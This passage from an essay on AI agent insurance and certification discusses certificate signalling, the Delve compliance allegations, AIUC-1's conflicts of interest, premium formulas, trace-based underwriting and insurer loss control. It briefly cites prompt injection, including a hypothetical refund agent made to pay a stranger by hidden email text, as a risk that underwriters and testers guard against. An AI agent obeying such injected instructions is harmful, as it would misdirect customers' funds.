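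Lamps were much easier to certify than AI agents. A lamp leaves the factory identical to the tested sample and stays that way until it breaks, whereas a test result for an agent that handles refunds can be out of date the next day. Engineers could measure the current at which a wire overheats and set a limit below it, but nobody knows an equivalent limit for an agent that answers open-ended questions. People also try to persuade agents to do harmful things, a problem that lamp testers did not face.

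The institutions differ too. Fire insurers were already paying for many electrical fires, so they could see from their claims what UL had missed. They also funded UL together, and UL did not sell insurance. Manufacturers paid UL to test their products, which always gave it a conflict of interest. But if UL had passed a dangerous product, the insurers that founded it would have paid for the fires.

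### What a certificate tells a customer

The hotel chain has to choose between two suppliers of refund agents, one careful and one careless, and it can't examine either product thoroughly. A certificate would help only if it were too expensive for the careless supplier to get. The economist Michael Spence developed this idea in 1973 to explain what an employer can learn from a degree.

Let *V* be the value of the certificate in extra contracts, *c* its total cost to a careful supplier and *k* its total cost to a careless one. Only the careful supplier gains from getting certified when *c* < *V* < *k*. Suppose *V* is $200,000 and the audit and tests cost $60,000. The careful supplier needs another $20,000 of work to pass, so it pays $80,000 and gains $120,000. The careless supplier would need $250,000 of repairs, for a total of $310,000, so it doesn't apply. The chain can therefore safely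 prefer the supplier with the certificate.

If the repairs cost only $100,000, the careless supplier would pay $160,000 in all to get certified and still gain $40,000. The certificate would no longer distinguish the two companies, but the hotel chain's guests would be better off because the careless supplier would have to repair its agent. This is the better result for an insurer that wants to prevent losses.

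If the auditor accepts invented paperwork, the careless supplier can get certified for little more than the $60,000 in fees, which is less than the careful one spends. The chain then can't tell from the certificate which supplier was careful, and the careless supplier's agent is unchanged. Critics call it safety-washing when a company gains a reputation for safety without doing the work. An insurer that gives a discount for the certificate raises *V*, which makes both cheating and honest effort more profitable. An insurer that relies more on the certificate therefore needs a better audit.

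Careless companies may want a certificate more than careful ones do, because they have fewer other ways to reassure customers. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman compared websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe with sites that didn't, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked sites for spam and malicious downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 per cent of the certified sites untrustworthy, against 2.5 per cent of the others. Sites with a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, which checked applicants more strictly, did slightly better than uncertified ones.

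The comparison is a little unfair to TRUSTe, because a privacy seal is not a guarantee that a site sends no spam. But in 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement over more than 1,000 cases in which TRUSTe had not carried out the annual review it advertised.

Auditors may misreport what they find when the companies they audit choose and pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. In a field experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors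 were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. A smokestack reading is easier to repeat than a judgment about an AI agent, so auditors of agents may have even more room to please their clients.

### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 an anonymous accuser, DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the start-up Delve had sold empty certificates on a large scale by faking evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for them and sending customers to firms that approved the reports without real checks. Delve sold software that helped companies obtain security credentials, chiefly SOC 2, a report in which an accounting firm assesses how a company protects its customers' data. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, preparing for SOC 2 normally takes six to twelve months, but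 Delve promised to do it in days. WeMoral also reports that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error, and that the start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve.

Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc. Templates could explain the identical wording, including the typing error, but not why Delve wrote conclusions before an auditor had reached any, if it did so.

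If the allegations are true, Delve had reduced *k* almost to its subscription fee. SOC 2 was much older and better known than any AI certificate, and the professional body for American accountants oversees it, yet customers apparently did not notice the problem. Chio, who runs the software company Coverbase, thinks the report discouraged them from looking, because buyers stop checking once a supplier hands one over. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds that the legal exposure may fall on the companies that relied on flawed certificates. An insurer that had reduced a premium because of such a report would have received nothing in return for the discount.

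Lovable, whose AI agent writes software for people who mostly cannot program, was one of the customers that left Delve. Nothing suggests that Lovable knew of any faked evidence. In August 2026 it announced an AIUC-1 certificate, which, according to Stan, comes with insurance through Lloyd's of London.

### What an insurance policy adds

An insurance policy looks like a stronger signal than a certificate because the insurer could lose money if it has misjudged the company. Stan makes this argument about Lovable and considers insurance a more concrete form of accountability than a voluntary code of conduct.

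A customer can usually see that a supplier has insurance and what the limit is, but not what the supplier paid for it. Suppose a careful supplier and a careless one both want to sell to a hotel chain. The careful one pays $30,000 for a $5 million limit, and the insurer, having found problems at the careless one, charges it $80,000 for the same limit. If cover is worth $200,000 in contracts to each supplier, both buy it, and the chain sees two identical proofs of insurance. The chain can use the policy to tell them apart only if the insurer refuses the careless one or the chain can find out what each paid.

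A promise to pay can also lose value as a signal once every company makes it. In late 2023, Microsoft promised to protect customers of its Copilot tools against copyright claims, which Trout, Dattani and Kvist treat as a credible sign of quality. Within months, companies from OpenAI to Adobe were offering similar protection. The promise was more informative when only Microsoft offered it, though customers of all these companies gained the protection.

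Customers also need to know whom the policy protects. Stan writes that customers who use a certified agent are insured against the failures the standard is meant to prevent. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) is worded more loosely. It describes insurers offering cover to companies that earn the certificate, and states that the policy "can now underwrite" the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. The hotel chain should therefore ask whether it can claim on the policy directly or would first have to sue its supplier.

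The number of customers who share the limit also matters. ElevenLabs says its platform runs more than three million agents. If a single $50 million limit, the most AIUC advertises, covered all of them, it would come to about $17 per agent. That might be enough for scattered mistakes, but not for one fault that affected most of the agents in the same week.

### AIUC's several jobs

AIUC-1 is still a small scheme. Announcements and listings name at least five certificate holders: ElevenLabs, Lovable, the automation company UiPath, the customer-service company Intercom, and Fieldguide, which makes software for accountants. A much larger group of security chiefs helped to develop the standard. AIUC counted more than 75 of them in February 2026, and TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* put the number at about 250 in September. These chiefs often decide which suppliers their companies may use, so *V* rises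 if they ask for the certificate.

At least three auditing firms take part. Schellman became the first in February (Schellman, 2026). BSI, the British standards organisation, audits operational controls, and Sensiba has provisional approval. According to Schellman, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while the audit firm gathers evidence, writes the report and guides the client through certification. According to TecnoAndroid, AIUC uses AI to run and analyse its roughly 5,000 tests, and people make the final check.

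Zeltser describes the conflicts of interest in this arrangement. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, tests the agent, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. The supplier chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which of its products to submit. Zeltser cites the security commentator Zack Korman, who argues that the arrangement creates a conflict at every step.

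Schellman is approved to audit against both ISO 42001 and AIUC-1. Its ISO 42001 approval comes from ANAB, the American accreditation body, which can withdraw it and does not sell AI insurance, whereas its AIUC-1 approval comes from AIUC. Fieldguide's position is more circular. Fieldguide (2026) announced that Schellman had audited its agents for AIUC-1 and that its platform now supports AIUC-1 audits of other companies. If the AIUC-1 tests miss a flaw, an agent that passed despite having it could help auditors approve other agents with the same flaw.

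AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on the agents it certifies would fall directly on AIUC. This is a serious answer, since a company that expects to pay for an agent's mistakes will want to know how often the agent makes them. TRUSTe, by contrast, paid nothing when a website it had certified infected a visitor's computer.

A company that sells both certificates and insurance has more reason to certify carefully if it pays the claims itself. When a managing general agent (MGA) issues a policy, the insurers behind it usually bear most of the losses. After a run of bad claims, the MGA would lose future commission and perhaps its right to issue policies. That would hurt a young company badly, but claims can take years to arrive, while the company receives income from certificates and premiums immediately. The published announcements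 don't include the share of each loss that AIUC bears.

An insurer also has no financial reason to worry about harm that its policy excludes or the part of a loss above the policy's limit, and it has little reason to worry about a certified company that buys no policy. Stan describes the certificate and the insurance as arriving together, but Fieldguide announced its certificate without mentioning any insurance.

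AIUC could answer much of this by publishing how many applicants failed, how many certified agents failed a later quarterly test, and what happened to their cover. The insurers behind the policies could go further by copying the Gujarat experiment and paying a firm, chosen by neither AIUC nor the supplier, to retest a random sample of certified agents. Governments could also license certifiers, as in proposals for independent verification organisations.

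Trout and colleagues, in the paper AIUC led, recommend dividing some of these jobs by having advisory bodies write standards and accredit auditors. They list these bodies separately from the insurers and MGAs that sell the policies. AIUC currently does the work of both groups.

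## Whether premiums depend on safety practice

After testing an applicant or accepting its certificate, an insurer still has to decide how much the result should affect the premium. If careful and careless companies pay the same premium, a company that already qualifies for cover saves nothing on its insurance by being more careful. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare premiums to a tax on harmful behaviour, which assumes that careful companies pay less. There is almost no public evidence that premiums for AI cover work this way, and the evidence from cyber insurance is mixed.

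### A formula for pricing an AI agent

Trout and colleagues propose a schematic formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − margin)

The expected loss is the average damage per year. It equals severity (the average cost of a failure) times probability (the chance of failure per use) times exposure (the number of uses per year). For the hotel chain's refund agent, the earlier estimate of $60,000 a year is $200 × 0.003 × 100,000.

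AI claims are scarce, so underwriters have to estimate the severity and probability of losses from other sources. Trout and colleagues suggest estimating severity from similar losses that didn't involve AI, since a chatbot that copies protected text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does. They would use red teaming to identify the worst cases and performance evaluations to estimate probability, instead of the tables of past claims that insurers normally use to set prices.

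Insurers usually estimate exposure from a company's revenue or size. Trout and colleagues call these measures crude, because a company that occasionally uses AI to summarise documents can have the same revenue as one that runs fleets of AI customer-service agents. They would rather measure how often the customer calls the model or how much text the model processes, much as some motor insurers track vehicles. Light users would then stop subsidising heavy ones. But a premium that depends only on use gives a company no reason to use its agents more carefully, only to use them less.

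The system factor covers features that the underwriter believes affect risk but can't yet measure precisely, such as how much of the agent's work a person checks. Trout and colleagues also want discounts to reflect how well a safeguard works. For example, the CaMeL design separates the agent's instructions from the data it reads, which guarantees protection against some prompt injections. Other defences try to recognise malicious text, and an inventive attacker can get past them. An underwriter applying these discounts has to avoid counting a safeguard twice, because the measured failure rate may already reflect it.

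The sector factor raises the premium where mistakes cost more. For example, regulators and investors are more likely to act against a company over an error in financial services than over an error in a shop's stock records.

The accumulation factor is an extra charge for the chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues think this risk is low or manageable for now but will grow quickly. Multiplying by this factor is a simplification, because if the hotel chain halved its own agent's failure rate, the formula would also halve the charge for a faulty model update, which the chain cannot prevent.

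Finally, the insurer divides by one minus the margin, which is the share of the premium meant to remain after claims. Trout and colleagues call this the profit margin, but it also has to pay for commission, staff and inspections. The formula leaves out the retention and the limit, which any real quote would include.

### When a discount pays for a safeguard

Suppose an application developer has an expected loss of $1.0 million a year, all of it insured, and 30 per cent of the premium goes to the insurer's costs and margin. The premium is $1.0 million ÷ 0.7, or about $1.43 million, which leaves the insurer $429,000 after expected claims. For $200,000 a year, the developer could employ people to check the AI agent's largest transactions, which would cut the expected loss to $0.6 million. The checks would prevent $400,000 of losses, twice what they cost, but whether the developer pays for them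 depends on how much the insurer would lower the premium.

| Discount | Premium saved | Developer's gain after paying for the checks | Insurer's gain if the developer adopts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $143,000 | −$57,000 | $257,000 |
| 25% | $357,000 | $157,000 | $43,000 |
| 40% | $571,000 | $371,000 | −$171,000 |

With a 10 per cent discount, the developer would lose money on the checks, so it wouldn't adopt them and the insurer would gain nothing. The 25 per cent discount covers their cost and leaves both companies better off, as would any discount between 14 and 28 per cent.

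The premium falls in proportion to the expected loss, so applying the formula strictly gives the 40 per cent discount. The insurer would be reluctant to offer it because its own costs don't fall by 40 per cent when a customer becomes safer, and they may rise if it has to confirm that the checks take place.

The discount can also be too small if the insurer doubts that the checks work. If the insurer believes they will prevent only $100,000 of losses, a quarter of the true figure, the formula gives a discount of $143,000, or 10 per cent, which is less than the checks cost. Falling prices can also make the discount too small. If competition halved the premium, a 25 per cent discount would be worth only $179,000.

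The developer may still have other reasons to adopt the checks. Under most policies it pays the first part of a loss itself (the retention), and a serious failure could drive customers away. If the checks saved it more than $57,000 a year in such losses, the 10 per cent discount would be enough to make them worthwhile.

### How fire insurers score a town

Working out a separate discount for every safeguard at every customer would take too long, so property insurers use a rating schedule, which converts a list of safeguards into a score they can use to set prices. The Insurance Services Office, which also wrote the standard AI exclusions, runs the best-known one, the Fire Suppression Rating Schedule. It descends from a schedule that American fire insurers introduced in 1915.

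The schedule gives a town up to 105.5 points for its ability to put out fires. The fire department's equipment, staffing and training count for 50 points, the water supply for 40, emergency communications for 10, and prevention work such as inspections for 5.5. The score places the town in one of ten classes, and many insurers charge less for buildings in the better ones. A town with 68 points is in Class 4, and hydrant improvements worth two points would move it into Class 3. Its council can therefore compare the cost of the improvements with the savings on residents' premiums.

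Trout and colleagues argue that insurers give these discounts because the schedules work, and they cite an estimate from the National Institute of Building Sciences that adopting up-to-date building codes saves $11 for every $1 spent. The estimate is good evidence for building codes, but it doesn't show how many towns adopted a code because of a discount.

They want bodies such as the Insurance Services Office to draw up a similar schedule for AI agents. It might award points for up-to-date safeguards, monitoring, stress test results and good governance. Its writers would have to decide how many points each was worth. Fire insurers can check their weights against a century of fires, but the first weights for AI would be mostly opinion, and companies would spend money on whatever earned the most points. Even so, a shared schedule would have insurers record the same facts about each customer,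 which would help them correct the weights as claims arrived.

### Pricing from an agent's logs

A more ambitious proposal is to price an agent from its traces, the logs of every action it takes. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this trace-economic underwriting. They argue that an insurer cannot price a model or product on its own, because the same action can be harmless for one customer and ruinous for another. They instead price each episode, which is one task that an agent performs for one customer.

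Their program sorts each logged action into a class, such as reading, writing, paying or deleting. It scores the action on how hard it is to undo, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it happened, and how clearly the log would prove that the agent caused a loss. The score for being hard to undo multiplies the others, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The program combines the scores, with extra weight on the most dangerous actions, to estimate the chance of a claim. It estimates the size of the claim from the customer's assets and applies the policy's retention and limit. The premium covers the expected claim plus a charge based on the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes.

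In one example, a coding agent repairs a program and then updates a company's live database. Most of its ten actions only read files or run tests. The estimated chance of failure stays at about 5 or 6 per cent until the agent runs the update without a trial run, which raises it to 23 per cent. The premium for this task is $12,324 on a possible loss of $29,200. Few companies would pay 42 per cent of the possible loss when they could back up the database instead. The log seems more useful here for stopping the agent than for setting a premium.

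Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 episodes and compared a single price for each product with prices based on traces. Using traces cut the average pricing error from $17,700 per episode to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while some financial companies underpaid by up to $55,000. In the simulation, the low-risk customers then dropped out, which raised the price for everyone else.

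But more accurate prices did not reduce the largest losses. Those fell only when the program used the scores to decide when to send a task for review or run it in isolation. On 1,000 real logs from coding agents, the program intervened in 19 per cent of episodes and cut the average of the worst 5 per cent of losses by 72 per cent, to about $3,100. A simpler rule, which intervened whenever an agent took an action on a list of dangerous ones, did so in 26 per cent of episodes and left that average at about $5,000.

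All of these dollar losses are simulated. In the experiment with 25,000 episodes, the program drew a probability of failure, then used it to generate a noisy log and calculate the expected loss, so a method that reads the log was almost certain to do well. In the 1,000 real logs, the agents' actions are real, but the researchers assigned the losses using their own rules, with 31 public incidents as a guide to their size.

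In a test on 5,000 real logs, the method ranked a failed task above a successful one about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Expert reviewers accepted 295 of 300 of the program's labels unchanged, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. They present the results as evidence about which policies work better, not as prices an insurer could charge. They also limit the method to agents with a defined role and restricted permissions, since a general-purpose agent has no comparable history for estimating its losses.

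### What cyber insurers told regulators

American insurers have to file their prices for many kinds of policy with state regulators. For *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues collected 96 rate schedules from filings made between 2007 and 2017. These schedules contain the tables and formulas an insurer uses to calculate its premiums.

Some insurers sold policies, mainly to small businesses, at the same price for every customer. One filing assumed a 0.20 per cent chance of a computer attack costing $49,800, an expected loss of $99.60. The insurer divided this by 0.65, which leaves it 35 per cent of the premium, to get a premium of $153. This is the formula from Trout and colleagues without a term for the customer's safety.

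Other filings adjusted the price for company size and industry. One table started at $5,000 for companies with up to $100 million of assets and multiplied that by about 4.8 for a $10 million limit. Another multiplied the price by 0.85 for construction companies and 1.20 for healthcare providers. A hospital with excellent security would still get the 1.20 multiplier under that table.

Some insurers did adjust premiums for security. One in California asked whether the applicant had an information security policy and whether it reviewed the policy at least once a year. The insurer multiplied the premium by 0.80 to 0.90 if both answers were yes and by 1.10 to 1.20 if both were no, so an applicant that answered no could pay up to 50 per cent more than one that answered yes. However, an applicant could earn the discount just by writing a policy and reviewing it every year.

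The insurers also had to explain their figures to regulators. One said it had developed its rates by "analyzing the rates of the main competitors", which the researchers interpret as using someone else's guess. Another took its adjustments for higher coverage limits from a different professional liability product. If insurers were guessing at the base price, they were probably also guessing at the value of good security.

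These filings are old, and they show what insurers told regulators rather than what customers paid. At least one insurer has since used more technical evidence. Coalition's *Cyber insurance and Data*, written with a pricing actuary at Swiss Re, describes a Florida price filing that combined technology variables with traditional rating factors.

### Discounts of 25 and 40 per cent

Trout and colleagues say that cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25 per cent for excellent security, such as multi-factor authentication, reliable backups, and software that detects attacks on individual computers. In 1997, according to getAbstract's summary of a history of cyber insurance, AIG backed an early internet security policy that gave a 25 per cent discount to companies certified by the National Computer Security Association. Premiums started at $2,500 a year, so the smallest customers would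 have saved $625, which is unlikely to have paid for much new security.

The *Cyber Insurance Pricing Guide* from hyperexponential, which sells pricing software, contradicts part of this claim. It says that most cyber policies now require these same precautions as a condition of cover and no longer reward them with a lower price. Both accounts come from companies with something to sell, and both could be true of different insurers. If hyperexponential is right, cyber insurers stopped relying on price once they were confident that a precaution mattered. For a company that needs insurance, a requirement is a stronger incentive than a 25 per cent discount, but it gives the company no reason to go beyond the minimum.

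Trout and colleagues report that nuclear plants' premiums vary by up to about 40 per cent depending on what engineers find when they assess a plant's safety. Nuclear insurers have advantages that AI insurers lack. There are few plants, each can justify a visit from engineers, and in the United States a single pool of insurers provides the liability cover, so no rival can offer a lower price and ask fewer questions. The 40 per cent figure is an upper limit, and it does not show how much a typical customer saves or whether the saving changed the customer's behaviour.

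### AI premiums in 2026

No AI insurer appears to have published a filing, a table of rates or a pair of quotes that shows how much a safeguard changes the premium. AIUC, Armilla and Testudo have published only general descriptions of their methods. Proeve reports in Insurance Thought Leadership that Cowbell added AI factors to its cyber risk ratings in July, but he does not say how much they count.

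The premiums may stay private. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues explain in *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (2019) that insurers can avoid some state rules by selling in the non-admitted, or surplus lines, market. Lloyd's insurers do much of their American business there, and Armilla, AIUC and Testudo all sell through Lloyd's. Their customers can therefore learn how much a safeguard lowers the premium only by asking for quotes with and without it, and outsiders can't check whether careful companies pay less.

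### Why revenue and sector may be enough for an insurer

An insurer can ignore safety in its prices and still make money, as long as its premiums cover its claims overall. A small premium can't cover the cost of inspecting a customer. The flat $153 cyber policy left the insurer about $53 for all its costs and profit. Romanosky and colleagues put typical cyber premiums at $10,000 to $25,000 a year. If AI premiums are similar, an insurer that keeps 35 per cent of a $25,000 premium has $8,750 for commission, staff and profit. The benchmark run that Gallagher Re priced at just under $5,000 would use more than half of that.

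Small premiums also limit the customer's incentive. A 25 per cent discount on a $25,000 premium saves $6,250 a year. That might persuade the hotel chain to change a payment limit, which costs almost nothing, but it would not cover the $60,000 audit and tests in the earlier certificate example.

Insurers also lack the data to set a discount with confidence. The Insurance Services Office (2017) listed missing data, short application forms and a competitive market among the difficulties of pricing cyber cover for small and medium-sized companies. A longer form might help the underwriter but send the customer to a rival with a shorter one. Even insurers of company directors find it hard to price good governance, despite having decades of lawsuits to study.

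Insurers can use revenue and sector to set premiums because they can confirm both from a company's accounts, and larger companies tend to have larger losses. A company can easily claim on a form to have a safeguard, but checking the claim is expensive. If the insurer gives a discount without checking, a careless company that makes the claim pays the same as a careful one, and the insurer collects too little from both. Until it can check cheaply, the insurer may do better to charge both the same premium with no discount.

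## Loss control while the policy is in force

An insurer saves money on every loss that is prevented, even if it charges careful and careless customers the same premium. While a policy is in force, its loss control can include inspections, repeated tests, warnings about new threats, advice on repairs and help in an emergency. Insurers were doing this long before they insured computer systems.

### Boiler inspectors and crash tests

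In the 1850s American steam boilers exploded at a rate of almost one every four days, according to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB). A group of businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, thought regular inspections would prevent many of these explosions, and that insurance would give factory owners a reason to allow the inspections. They founded the company in 1866, and manufacturers soon built boilers to its "Hartford Standards". Munich Re, which now owns HSB, reports that HSB carries out more than 1.5 million inspections a year.

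In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for the fiftieth anniversary of American boiler insurance, Fitch put the cost of inspection at about half of all premium income. He cited figures for 1915, when inspectors found 178,992 defects, from corroded plates to overloaded safety valves, and classed 22,077 as dangerous. He warned that cutting the inspection budget could raise an insurer's losses by much more than it saved.

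These counts don't show how many explosions the inspectors prevented. Inspection also took place without insurance. An association in Manchester began inspecting boilers in 1855 without covering explosions. Fitch also noted that locomotive boilers, most of them uninsured, seemed to explode less often after American federal regulators took control of their design and inspection. Insurers contributed by paying for inspectors and giving owners a reason to let them in.

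Car insurers instead fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests new models and publishes ratings. Trout and colleagues describe a cycle in which manufacturers redesign cars to score better, regulators can then raise the legal minimum, and the institute makes its tests harder. They report that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27 per cent lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and attribute much of the fall to the ratings. Cars changed in many other ways between those years, so it isn't clear from this comparison how much of the fall the institute caused. One advantage of ratings over inspection is that they can influence manufacturers that no insurer has as a customer.

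### Quarterly tests and an annual audit

Trout and colleagues propose that AI insurers begin with frequent audits and later rely on data from cloud and model providers. An auditor would first check a company's technical safeguards, working practices (such as when an agent must hand over to a person) and legal policies. Testers would then repeat performance evaluations or red teaming about every three months, using the latest methods, and the auditor would repeat the full audit every year. AIUC already runs such a scheme.

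The application developer would have time to repair faults between audit rounds. Suppose testers find that hidden text in a guest's email can make the hotel chain's refund agent pay a stranger. The insurer explains the fault to the developer and suggests a repair, such as removing the agent's permission to change bank details. The developer keeps its certificate and its insurance terms if it fixes the fault before the second round. Otherwise, the insurer can raise the premium or decline to renew.

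Some useful advice costs little to follow, such as giving an AI agent only the permissions its task requires. IT Brew's *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* (2025) gives the example of an agent that gathers figures for a chief financial officer's quarterly report. The agent needs to read the financial systems, but it doesn't need every permission the officer has. An insurer that has seen one customer grant an agent too many permissions can warn the others.

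If an AI insurer spent half of a $25,000 premium on loss control, as boiler insurers did, it would have $3,125 a quarter, which would not pay for even one broad benchmark run. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers still need loss control during the policy to learn which safeguards reduce claims.

### Usage data from cloud and model providers

Insurers could monitor customers more cheaply by using records that providers already hold. Cyber insurers have similar arrangements with cloud companies that let them see a customer's security settings and sell smaller policies profitably. Trout and colleagues list the data that AI insurers might want, and most of it could embarrass or expose the customer.

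| Data from the provider | What the insurer could learn | Why the customer might object |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, and whether the provider's content filter is on | Whether the system still matches the one it tested | A disabled filter could count against the customer after a loss |
| How often the provider blocks requests or the customer hits usage limits | Whether someone is attacking or misusing the agent | Frequent blocks could raise the premium |
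| How often the customer replaces its access keys | Whether it follows basic security practice | An old key could be evidence of negligence |
| Structure of the agent's instructions | What limits the developer has set | The instructions may be a trade secret |
| Logs of the agent's actions | How often it pays or deletes, and whether people approve those actions | Logs may contain guests' names, bookings and payments |
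| Ratio of input to output, and anonymised summaries of output | Whether the agent has moved into new work, such as from customer support to financial advice | The summaries could reveal business plans |

The insurer could get much of the benefit from the least sensitive data. For example, a notice that the refund agent had moved to a new model would be enough to prompt a new test, without showing the insurer any guest's booking.

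An insurer that pays a claim may try to recover the money from the frontier developer whose model caused the loss, which gives developers a reason to share evidence of their customers' mistakes more readily than evidence of their own. A developer's records would also miss any work the customer gave to a rival's model or to a model running on the customer's own computers.

The law firm Browne Jacobson, in an article on Mondaq, expects insurers to demand monitoring of AI systems, as they now demand multi-factor authentication, and to offer worse terms or no cover without it. The firm argues that insurers will have to judge the quality of the monitoring, since alerts don't prevent harm if nobody acts on them. Some companies will have to collect similar data anyway, because the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to track performance throughout a system's life once those rules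 apply.

### Help during an incident

A cyber policyholder that discovers a break-in can usually call a hotline at any hour. The insurer then brings in a lawyer, known as a breach coach, who hires investigators and public relations advisers from the insurer's approved list. Trout and colleagues think AI insurers can copy most of this, but would need to add engineers who can stop a malfunctioning agent or restore an earlier version.

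In the overnight refund attack described earlier, 5,000 payments cost the hotel chain's insurer about $2.4 million. If an engineer had stopped the agent after 500 payments by withdrawing its permission to pay, the loss would have been $249,500 and the insurer would have paid $149,500. A fast response team can therefore save the insurer far more than it costs.

The team can also find out what went wrong so that other customers can avoid it. Trout and colleagues want investigators to reconstruct the agent's inputs, actions and decisions, and then ask why the company deployed it that way. Investigators may have to work quickly, because if a web page contained a malicious instruction, its owner could change or delete the page before anyone copied it.

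### What AI insurers offer now

Repeated testing is the most developed service. AIUC sells it together with insurance, as its founders explain in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Munich Re tracks the models it insures.

The other services are mostly plans. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to start partnering with model providers, and they describe technical response to AI incidents as "nascent". They expect either new specialist firms or existing cyber firms to take on this work. IT Brew found in December 2025 that products for tracking what AI agents do were still immature.

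There seem to be no public figures on how many AI policyholders use these services. A company that wants to keep an AIUC-1 certificate has to take the quarterly tests, but outsiders can't see how many faults the tests find or how quickly developers repair them. Boiler insurers published the number of dangerous defects found each year, and AI insurers could do the same without naming customers.

### The 29 per cent loss ratio

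Trout and colleagues' main numerical evidence comes from cyber insurance. They report that the best quarter of cyber insurers had loss ratios (claims divided by premiums) averaging 29 per cent over the last eight years, well below the market average, and they credit loss control for part of the difference. Their chart covers only seven years, 2018 to 2024, and the 20 largest groups, so the best quarter is five groups. Their wording could also mean that the ratios were 29 per cent below the market's, but a ratio of 29 per cent fits better with the 36 per cent advertised by Corvus, a specialist cyber insurer that they cite for comparison.

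An insurer can reach a loss ratio of 29 per cent without making anybody safer. Suppose its 100 customers each pay $25,000 and together cause $1.25 million of claims, a loss ratio of 50 per cent.

| What the insurer does | Premiums | Claims | Loss ratio | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps customers repair faults | $2.50 million | $725,000 | 29% | $525,000 |
| Drops the 20 customers with the worst risks | $2.00 million | $580,000 | 29% | None; the 20 still lose $670,000 |
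| Raises each premium to $43,100 | $4.31 million | $1.25 million | 29% | None |

A policy that covers less also has a lower loss ratio. Trout and colleagues themselves report that insurance covers only 28 per cent of the losses in an average breach at an insured company. Luck also affects loss ratios, because large cyber claims are rare. If 20 identical insurers were ranked by their results each year, the top five would look skilled.

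Trout and colleagues reply that price alone can't explain the differences. During the ransomware surge, the gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, which they take as a sign that disciplined insurers suffered less. But the gap would have widened just as much if claims had risen by 40 per cent at every insurer while premiums stayed the same, because every loss ratio would have risen by 40 per cent.

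Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses, published by the insurer Allianz, in which losses at insured companies rose by about 70 per cent over four years while losses across the economy rose by about 250 per cent. This is better evidence than insurers' margins because it measures losses. However, companies with cyber cover have already satisfied an underwriter, and they may have been improving their security faster than others for reasons unrelated to insurance. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers reduce harm, partly because the prospect of an insurance payout can encourage criminals.

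An insurer could settle much of this by offering a service to a randomly chosen half of its customers and comparing the two halves' claims. A large cyber insurer probably has enough customers to try it, but an AI insurer with a few dozen policies does not.

### Advice that benefits a rival

Even an insurer that knows its advice works may not recover the cost of providing it. Suppose it spends $20,000 helping the application developer repair its agent, which cuts expected claims by $15,000 a year. The insurer is $5,000 behind after the first year and, if the developer stays at the same premium, $10,000 ahead after the second. But policies usually last a year, and at renewal a rival can offer the safer developer a lower price without paying for the repair.

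Research has the same problem on a larger scale. If an insurer with a tenth of the market pays $2 million for a study that prevents $10 million of claims across the industry, it saves only $1 million. If ten equal insurers share the cost, each pays $200,000 and saves $1 million. Car insurers do this through the IIHS, and Trout and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI. HSB largely avoided the problem in its early decades because, according to Fitch, it was the only boiler insurer in the United States until 1883.

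Major cyber insurers did not form CyberAcuView to pool their data until 2021, although competition law already allowed some sharing. Trout and colleagues think AI insurers have less to lose by pooling data, because it goes out of date so quickly. Much of it is also less sensitive. For example, the rate at which an agent makes up answers doesn't identify a customer or help an attacker.

### Why lawyers avoid written reports

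Policyholders may not want loss-control advice in writing. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022 about what happens after a cyberattack. American law lets a company keep confidential its communications with a lawyer about legal advice (attorney-client privilege) and much of what it prepares for an expected lawsuit (work-product immunity). Companies therefore often have a lawyer hire the investigators, hoping these protections will cover their findings.

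After courts refused to protect investigators' reports at Capital One and Rutter's from disclosure, many lawyers stopped asking for reports. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged one, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. Recommendations worried them most, because if an investigator lists nine improvements and the client makes three, a plaintiff can point to the other six after the next attack. One lawyer usually replied to such lists, "that's great but don't put those in the report".

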